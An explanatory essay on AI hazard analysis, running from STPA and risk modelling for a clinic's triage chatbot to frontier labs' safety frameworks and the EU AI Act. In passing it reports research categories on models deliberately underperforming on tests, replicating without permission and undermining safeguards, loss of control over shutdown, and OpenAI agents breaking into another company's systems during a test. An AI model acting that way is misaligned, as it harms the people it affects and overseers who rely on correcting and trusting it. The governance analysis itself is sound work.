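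The clinic already had the heart attack on its list, and the nurse's workload had come up in the pre-mortem. A free discussion might well have missed the other four. In the Monday case, the assistant gave the right answer, so a team looking for wrong answers would have no reason to bring it up.

Each row can become a requirement. For the Monday case, the assistant must reassess urgency whenever a patient with a booking writes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that every such requirement traces back to a hazard and a loss, so a later developer who wants to delete the rule can see what it is for. A tester can easily check the rule by booking a routine appointment and then writing "it's much worse today", a sequence that a random sample of single messages would never include.

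The rule doesn't help a patient who gets worse and doesn't write. The clinic could have the assistant check on patients after two days, but that is a new control action, so the clinic should ask the same questions about it, such as who reads the replies on the nurse's day off.

### Outside the diagram

This control structure doesn't include the daughter who writes for her father, so none of the six rows is about her. The questions thoroughly cover only what someone has included in the diagram.

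In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. One finding was that slow monitoring can make an otherwise sound safeguard useless. They left out FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to dangers that come from interactions between them. They acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

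They answer that the methods make such judgements open to inspection, which is an advantage over a brainstorm. A reviewer can see that the clinic's diagram leaves out relatives, whereas a list of ideas doesn't show whether anybody considered them. But the reviewer has to know that relatives write to the clinic to notice the omission. Mylius suggests a more modest use, running STPA to check the coverage of the safety measures a company already has.

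The analysis quickly becomes very long when the diagram covers more of the system. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o for much of the listing. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Listing the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. But many of the entries are mild, such as a lack of personalisation, and the researchers reported that the work quickly became unmanageable.

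They then designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, no central way to monitor the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They didn't pursue another hazard on their list, that the chatbot might send people onto trails in dangerous conditions. They only meant to demonstrate the method, but a product team with 50 hazards and a week to work on them would also have to choose which to address. Hong and colleagues want developers to judge severity and set the focus themselves, and warn against relying on the language model for the whole analysis.

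The demonstration was more convincing about safeguards. The researchers had planned a dashboard to show when the chatbot was performing badly. When they applied the fixed questions to the people who would use the dashboard, they realised that nothing in the plan made anyone check it regularly, or keep checking after too many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the person responsible.

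An AI tool that helps with hazard analysis can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and lists hazards such as emailing a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors.

General-purpose models are harder to analyse because they have no fixed use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that engineers developed many hazard methods for bounded, predictable systems. With a general model, the same company may be both supplier and user, and other firms may adapt the model for purposes its developer never considered. Rismani and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only one use, a filmmaker's sketches, so we can learn little from their analysis about someone who uses the same demo to fake receipts.

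Defenders reply that teams should prioritise. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accept that nobody can list every route to harm for such a system, and recommend concentrating on the scenarios that add most to the total risk. This is reasonable advice for a team with limited time, but it is partly circular, because the team needs some idea of how dangerous a scenario is before leaving it out.

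### Scores and probabilities

FMEA ranks failures by multiplying their scores for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose the clinic gives the missed heart attack 10, 2 and 9, which makes 180, and the wrong type of appointment 4, 8 and 6, which makes 192. The appointment error then takes priority. If a colleague gives the heart attack a 3 for occurrence instead, its product rises to 270 and the order reverses. Multiplying also treats a severity of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a 4, though the people who chose the scores may have meant only that it was worse.

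Ziosi and colleagues warn that such numbers can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Touzet and colleagues also warn against giving figures too much weight because they look exact. They still want more numbers, provided each one belongs to a step in a causal explanation.

They call this risk modelling. A team first writes a scenario that runs from an initiating event, through the conditions and safeguards along the way, to a specific harm. It then estimates the likelihood and severity of the steps. The clinic might model its missed heart attack like this:

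- Ten patients a year write to the assistant while having a heart attack.
- One in five of them describes it as indigestion.
- The assistant marks half of those cases as non-urgent.
- Half of those patients don't ring or go to hospital anyway.
- Two in five of those who wait die because of the delay.

deaths per year = 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

This is one death in five years, the same as the clinic's initial guess, but the clinic can now see where the figure comes from and how a mitigation would change it. If follow-up questions reduced the assistant's error rate from one in two to one in ten, the result would fall to 0.04 deaths a year, or one death in 25 years.

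But the clinic has made up all these inputs. If each of the four fractions could be half or double the estimate, the answer could be anything from one death in 80 years to about three a year. The steps may also depend on each other. People who call a heart attack indigestion may be the same people who hate making a fuss, so perhaps nine in ten of them would stay at home, which alone would raise the figure from 0.2 to 0.36 deaths a year.

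Touzet and colleagues recommend techniques for both problems. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeats a calculation thousands of times, drawing each input from a range, to show how widely the results vary. A Bayesian network is a diagram showing how the chance of one event depends on another.

Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that builds such models. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each success would cause. Experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve security puzzles of a given difficulty. Collecting expert estimates for one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI tested language models as a cheaper source. SaferAI treated the factors as independent,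 assumed that defences wouldn't improve, and had not yet checked the results against real incidents.

A commenter on the SaferAI post doubted that these calculations work better than asking experts how much damage they expect. Experts can allow for attackers who try more often once attacks become profitable, and for victims who improve their defences, while a chain of fixed probabilities leaves both out. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that a model shows where the risk comes from, but they conceded that they hadn't compared the two approaches. Until someone does, these models are more useful for finding the weak step in a chain than for estimating the total risk.

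Supporters often cite nuclear power. A 1975 US study was the first to systematically estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had traced much of the danger to seemingly minor events, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such events.

The comparison has limits, because nuclear engineers can draw on component tests and operating records. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the calculation fails for a loss of control over AI. Researchers have no agreed way to divide such an event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as an estimate.

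Other industries don't rely on probabilities alone either. Touzet and colleagues point out that an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy doesn't use probabilistic estimates to certify that its submarines are safe from flooding, because nobody can verify the estimates.

The clinic could similarly require a person to read the message before any patient with known heart disease gets a routine appointment. Touzet and colleagues warn that it is hard to give guarantees for AI because developers can't fully explain how a model works. This rule avoids that problem because ordinary software can look up the patient's record and block the booking, whatever the model's output. It protects only patients whose heart disease is on record, so the clinic would still need its estimates for everyone else.

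### Why AI teams rarely do it

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked people in the field how they analysed hazards. They approached 37 people they knew or had been referred to, and eight agreed to a half-hour interview. Two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance to check they could get approval to discuss the subject. The researchers suspected that people were wary because admitting knowledge of a risk can bring liability.

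All eight participants thought the work mattered, but only one described a formal process that a company tracked. Formal methods appeared mostly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, companies had little incentive to do hazard analysis, and some avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could blame them later. One participant had introduced a new method at a company. The company liked the thinking it encouraged but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, and one company wouldn't pay for specialised software. A consultant complained that some organisations did the analysis mainly to keep newer staff happy.

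One former employer paid a bonus to staff who reported a possible failure that later happened. This rewards people for speaking up, but as described, staff would get nothing if their warning led the company to prevent the failure.

Interviews with eight volunteers can't show how common any of this is, and these took place before the chatbot boom. But they suggest that cheaper analysis would solve only part of the problem. A language model can list a thousand hazards for two dollars, but a company that fears liability may not want a written record of the hazards it knew about.

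It also would not change who takes part. One participant said that everyone at the company was supposed to think about safety, but that the team usually left a designer out of its hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Martelaro and colleagues argue that people who study users should help with hazard analysis, because they are closest to the people who would be harmed.

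## How frontier labs choose which scenarios count

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has unusually explicit rules for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, and the second is dated 15 April 2025.

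### Five criteria

OpenAI tracks an AI capability most closely if it creates a risk that is:

1. **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI has tests, or could build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario ends in severe harm.
4. **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome using the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
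5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. It chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on other policies for lesser harms.

At 0.2 deaths a year, the clinic's missed heart attack falls far below this threshold. If 10,000 clinics used the same assistant, the error would kill about 2,000 people a year. That might count as severe, since OpenAI doesn't require the deaths to happen in one event. But the error would probably still fail the last two criteria, because receptionists misjudged heart attacks long before 2021 and the deaths would come one at a time, giving the developer a chance to correct the assistant.

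Three "tracked categories" meet all five criteria, in OpenAI's judgement:

- biological and chemical capabilities, which could help people make weapons
- cybersecurity capabilities, which could help people automate attacks
- AI self-improvement, which could speed up AI research until human oversight can't keep up

Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no real precedent. In self-improvement, for example, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that, for several months, a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

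OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. In all three categories, it committed to halting development at Critical until it had determined what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI also has five "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. The categories cover acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without permission, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities, develop ways to measure them, and publish summaries where it can.

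OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its list of tracked categories, although such a weapon could kill thousands of people. One reason was plausibility, since anyone building a weapon faces large physical barriers, such as getting the material. The other was OpenAI's limited ability to test for the risk, since researchers can't fully study the subject without access to classified information.

### Three scenarios

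OpenAI has only briefly explained why it leaves out persuasion, and its framework doesn't discuss emotional dependence as a candidate. The last two columns of this table are therefore based on OpenAI's definitions, not its conclusions.

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Slow emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes for changed opinions, disputed for mass deaths | Yes for one person, harder to trace for thousands |
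| Measurable | Yes, through substitutes for the real task | Partly: researchers can measure changed opinions but hardly a changed election | Partly: researchers can grade replies but not months of someone's life before release |
| Severe | Yes | Only if it leads to something like mass violence | Only if OpenAI adds up harms to many separate people |
| Net new | Yes, for a novice | Only because of scale and cost | Only because of scale and cost |
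| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |

The biological weapon scenario fits the criteria best. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what all the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests measure the risk only indirectly, because a model that can answer such questions may still be unable to get a novice through the work. An epidemic takes time to spread, so the scenario qualifies mainly because people may have no good way to stop it.

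Persuasion was on OpenAI's list until 2025. The 2023 version defined the high level as roughly the skill of someone who could change a whole country's mind. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still named persuasion among the risks it evaluated, along with potential "unknown unknowns". Less than ten weeks later, OpenAI released a new version without either. Its list of twelve changes includes the removal of persuasion but doesn't mention the unknown unknowns.

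OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society and the risks didn't fit its criteria. It referred to its definition of severe harm but didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes persuasion most clearly, because opinions usually change over months and other people can argue back. An election result may still be very hard to reverse, however. The case for excluding persuasion on severity is weaker. A manipulated election isn't measured in deaths or money, but propaganda has helped to bring about massacres, and the severity criterion requires only one plausible scenario that ends in severe harm.

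Whether emotional dependence counts depends on whether OpenAI adds up harms to individual users. If 500 million people use a chatbot, and dependence on it contributes to a suicide or another grave injury for one in 100,000 of them, that is 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Each death would be sudden and permanent, but the total would grow slowly enough for the company to change the product before reaching the threshold. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether "the outcome" is one death or all 5,000 cases.

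OpenAI's "net new" test excludes fewer scenarios than it seems to, because an outcome that existed before 2021 still counts if frontier AI makes it possible on a new scale or at a new cost. Propaganda and lonely people's attachments to machines are both older than that, but a model that holds a separate conversation with every voter might pass the test, and so might a companion that millions of people talk to every night.

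### When another policy handles the harm

Another part of the company may still address a harm that the framework excludes. OpenAI forbids customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, trains its models under rules against political manipulation, and investigates influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and rely on these measures instead.

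For each tracked category, OpenAI sets a threshold in advance and tests every new frontier model against it. Under its own rules, it can't release a model above the threshold until the safeguards are good enough. Monitoring misuse can catch a group running a propaganda campaign, but only after the campaign has started, and it doesn't measure how persuasive a new model is. OpenAI has set no level of persuasiveness at which it promises to hold a model back.

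In a 2025 account of how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI can therefore test for a harm before release even if the framework doesn't include it. But this test only uses a language model to check whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Someone could come to depend on a chatbot even if every reply was acceptable.

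### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restored persuasion to one of the company's lists of risks as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework also covers cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and explains how OpenAI meets new legal duties in California and the European Union.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, and divides each into tiers of capability. It added harmful manipulation to the list because of the law, but has set no tiers or threshold for it and calls its approach "exploratory". It says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand, which is close to the position it took when it dropped persuasion.

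This document also has a much lower threshold for severity, which is a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A bomb that killed 60 people would be above this threshold but far below the 2025 one. The 5,000 people harmed by a chatbot would reach the 2025 figure but wouldn't count here, because no single incident connects them.

The older framework stayed in force. When OpenAI (2026) published the new one, it called the older framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated three new models in the same tracked categories as before. It rated all three High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none High in self-improvement.

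Larger changes followed in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test and an upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach broader than its existing framework. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the wording of the threshold had barely changed since 2025.

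The announced changes are mostly about when OpenAI guards against a risk. It now requires more monitoring and isolation while models are still in training. In September it published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. These changes could matter a great deal for a model that is dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, but they do much less for persuasion or dependence, which mainly affect people after release.

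### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, as one source of its criteria. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, such as people with little skill obtaining biological weapons. It then worked back to threat scenarios, which describe who might cause the outcome and how, and from there to the abilities a model would need. Meta committed to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario. Meta's four criteria for an outcome closely resemble OpenAI's, except that OpenAI added measurability.

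Working backwards lets a team name an outcome before it knows how to test for it. But the starting list still limits the rest of the analysis, much as the control diagram did in the clinic's hazard analysis. Meta's list covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one of them. It then tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a level. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected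 to cause severe harm.

Anthropic's rules changed more in form. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also introduced regular reports on the threats Anthropic is considering, its models' capabilities, its safeguards and how much risk it thinks remains. Such a report can explain a judgement that a simple threshold would hide, but it gives readers who disagree less to hold the company to. In an earlier version, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it.

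So companies looking at the same kind of technology came to different decisions about persuasion within a year:

| Company | What it did about persuasion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped tracking it in April 2025, then listed harmful manipulation without a threshold in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
| Meta | Had no separate category in 2025, but included large-scale fraud and scams under cybersecurity |
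| Anthropic | Left it out in 2024 as not well enough understood |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind may agree about what the models can do and still disagree about what a threshold for persuasion should measure. Google DeepMind's threshold depends largely on how much a model can change beliefs and behaviour, which researchers can study in experiments with volunteers. OpenAI looked for risks that would lead to thousands of casualties or enormous losses, which no such experiment can show. Google DeepMind's decision is good evidence that a company can write a threshold for persuasion, but not that the threshold is in the right place, because someone still has to decide how large a change counts as substantial.

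Neither approach deals well with dependence that develops slowly. Google DeepMind's level concerns a person who misuses a model to manipulate others, but users can become dependent on a companion chatbot without anyone misusing it.

### Is a short list better?

For each risk on its tracked list, a company has to build tests, run them on every new frontier model and, in the worst case, stop development. It also has to pay for safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company that made the same promises about fifty risks would probably keep few of them. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it described the criteria as a way to choose which capabilities to prepare for in advance. That is a good reason to prioritise sudden, irreversible harms, because the company can respond to other harms after they appear.

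The reply is that slow harms can be corrected only if somebody measures them. A company that watches for propaganda campaigns will detect some organised ones but may miss a general shift in what its users believe. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people under authoritarian governments. An average effect across all users would be the wrong measure for these groups.

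Some researchers defend the removal of persuasion on practical grounds. One, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously and didn't work for OpenAI, said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But OpenAI describes benefits in all three categories it kept, including cures from biology and better defences from cybersecurity, so having good uses as well as bad ones doesn't set persuasion apart.

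The difficulty of measuring some risks is a stronger defence of not tracking them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique, objects that the rules apply only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. But a company that tracks only what it can measure will get better at understanding and testing for those risks, while the others stay vague. The research categories could prevent this, because a capability can enter them before a good test exists. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there when it took them off the tracked list, but it didn't put persuasion there and didn't explain why.

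The weakest part of OpenAI's position is its decision to leave persuasion off the research list, where the company's main obligation would have been to keep studying it. The arguments about staff time and clear thresholds support keeping the list of risks that can halt development short, but they don't justify this omission. OpenAI said it would continue to study the persuasive and emotional effects of its models anyway, so listing persuasion might have added little work.

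Critics also don't trust companies to choose their own risks. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, worried that companies might drop risks from their rules just as their systems were getting close to posing them. Neither had direct evidence of OpenAI's motives. But Bogen's concern doesn't depend on motives, because it would be hard to tell an honest revision of the list from a self-serving one.

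A voluntary document arguably deserves some credit for existing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, but was still glad to see an update that it wasn't strictly required to make. Publishing the list also let outsiders compare February's version with April's and notice what OpenAI had removed.

OpenAI's "net new" test counts old harms that occur on a new scale and uses a fixed baseline of about 2021, which weakens the complaint that it excuses existing harms. A company that compared each model with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases, each of them hardly new. But OpenAI's baseline isn't fixed when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has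 happened, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Clear thresholds also do little to define how safe the company has to be once a model crosses them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, found the 2025 version better organised than the old one but "underspecified", partly because OpenAI didn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A short list can therefore make clear that OpenAI has to act but still leave the company to judge whether it has done enough.

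### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models for the tracked categories. It also reads the test results for each model, judges the safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group also recommends changes to the framework, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them.

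The people who choose the scenarios also decide which models the rules cover. The day before it published its 2025 framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The advisory group settles unclear cases. A company can list a harm and still not test a particular product for it, if it decides that the product doesn't need the tests.

The 2025 framework doesn't say who may propose a new risk. OpenAI is more specific in the 2026 governance document, where proposals for updates may come from:

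- the Safety Advisory Group
- the heads of safety systems and of preparedness
- the chief information security officer
- the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel
- executive leadership

OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the company needs. The list doesn't include ordinary employees, users or outside researchers. Employees can report suspected violations of the 2025 framework, raise concerns about how the company applies it and ask for a summary of test results, but none of these is quite the same as saying that a risk is missing. OpenAI consults outside experts "where appropriate", but it decides whom to consult and when.

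The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records a spokesperson saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Those three subjects are OpenAI's tracked categories. Assigning leaders to them is sensible, but it leaves open who is responsible for noticing a risk outside those categories.

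Outsiders can see some of the risks that OpenAI removed, because it explained the changes to persuasion and nuclear weapons in 2025. The 2026 document also requires it to publish its reasons for any material update within 30 days. Neither the explanation nor the requirement covers scenarios that the advisory group rejected or never saw. OpenAI documents the group's decisions internally but doesn't promise to publish a list of rejected risks.

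In November 2026, OpenAI gave access to four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This lets outsiders see much more closely how well the company handles the risks it has chosen. They could review its choice of risks only if they also saw the scenarios it considered but left out.

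## The European Union's requirement to write risk scenarios

OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on one of its lists in 2026 because of European law. The EU's AI Act requires two groups of companies to work out in advance how their products could do harm. One group makes high-risk systems, meaning AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or emergency medical care. The other builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

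### Foreseeable risks and foreseeable misuse

The clinic's assistant could well count as high-risk, since the Act's list includes systems that triage emergency patients. Most of the duties would fall on the supplier, not the clinic. The risk management article, as given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the supplier to do four things throughout the product's life:

1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
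2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light once the product is on the market.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

Under the Act, as in the ISO/IEC guidance on impact assessment, misuse needn't be deliberate, so it includes predictable behaviour such as writing "chest pain" to get an earlier slot, and probably also treating a three-week wait as a medical opinion. The Act also counts unintended uses that result from interaction with other systems.

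The fourth step refers only to the first, but a supplier probably has to reduce the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them. A later paragraph requires it to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated in all the steps, as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, so the supplier makes the first decision.

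The supplier also has to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. The supplier of the clinic's assistant, for example, would have to write down before testing what share of badly described heart attacks the assistant may miss.

One paragraph limits the article to risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. In one of the clinic's scenarios, patients who can't type wait forty minutes on the phone because the clinic has cut its phone staff. The supplier could argue that staffing is the clinic's responsibility. The receptionist could reply that a sentence in the instructions about keeping the phones staffed would have been adequate information.

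These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months for standalone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, without changing what they require. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, and the clinic's assistant might be one of them if it counts as a medical device. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment only delayed the problem.

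### Four compulsory risks

The rules for general-purpose models came first. Since August 2025, companies with the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of such models. The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must include:

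- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

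OpenAI had taken nuclear weapons and persuasion off its tracked list only three months earlier.

Signatories must also compile a list of further risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They must consider past incidents, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, public mental health, concentration of power and the welfare of animals. Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic.

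Slow emotional dependence on a chatbot is more likely to qualify as a systemic risk under the Code than to meet OpenAI's own criteria. It falls under public mental health, and the Code treats speed and irreversibility only as factors that contribute to a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI requires one or the other. But a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company could point out that people became attached to much weaker chatbots. A critic could answer that a model with a good memory and a convincing voice creates a different kind of attachment. The company decides, at least at first, whether the risk qualifies.

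A company has to describe its process to the AI Office and keep track of its "key decisions" in case the office asks. The Code doesn't expressly require a list of the risks the company rejected. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office is enforcing the law partly against criteria that companies set themselves. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to make them.

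### From a listed risk to a decision

Samwald and colleagues require scenarios for each systemic risk to be "appropriate" in number and level of detail, but don't specify either further. They define a scenario as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise, which is nearly circular. They don't require a scenario to include particular elements, such as an attacker, a victim or a sequence of events.

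The company must then build on its scenarios to model the risk, by specifying the pathways through which the harm could come about. A scenario that reads "the model manipulates voters" would be too vague for this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, has published a template with sample scenarios, tests and safeguards, but notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's wording.

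Suppose a company is about to release a new chatbot model and starts from harmful manipulation.

In one scenario, a campaign group uses the model to hold private conversations with 200,000 undecided voters three weeks before a regional election. Each voter thinks they are chatting with a neighbour. The model records what worries each voter and steers them towards one candidate.

**Test.** The company recruits 2,000 volunteers and asks how they would vote in an invented referendum. Half talk to the model for twenty minutes, and half read a leaflet with the same arguments. Afterwards, 9% of the first group and 4% of the second have switched to the side the company was promoting. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 7.

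**Estimate.** If the effect carried over to the election, the campaign would win about 10,000 more votes with the model than with leaflets. It might not carry over, because voters also hear from the other side and may change their minds again before polling day. The Code lets the company express the probability and severity of harm in words or numbers, so "unlikely, but high impact" would be an acceptable format.

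Before the test, the company decided that a difference of 8 points would be unacceptable without further safeguards. It also set a safety margin of 2 points, so the result had to be below 6. The best estimate, 5, is below that limit, but the top of the range, 7, is above it.

The Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify which of these two numbers the company should use or whether 8 was the right starting point. The company has to justify its choices to the AI Office, whose staff could disagree.

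If the company decides that the risk is unacceptable, it has to act before proceeding. It might block accounts that hold thousands of conversations under different names, and then it would have to identify, analyse and judge the risk again. The model would be just as persuasive, so the new decision would depend on how easily a campaign could get round the block.

For the four compulsory risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, including one that the model hasn't reached. They may use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks they have added themselves. OpenAI signed the Code but has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

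### Who has signed, and what the regulator has done

In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek weren't on the list either.

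A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code must show their compliance in some other way. Signing the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later (EOC, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

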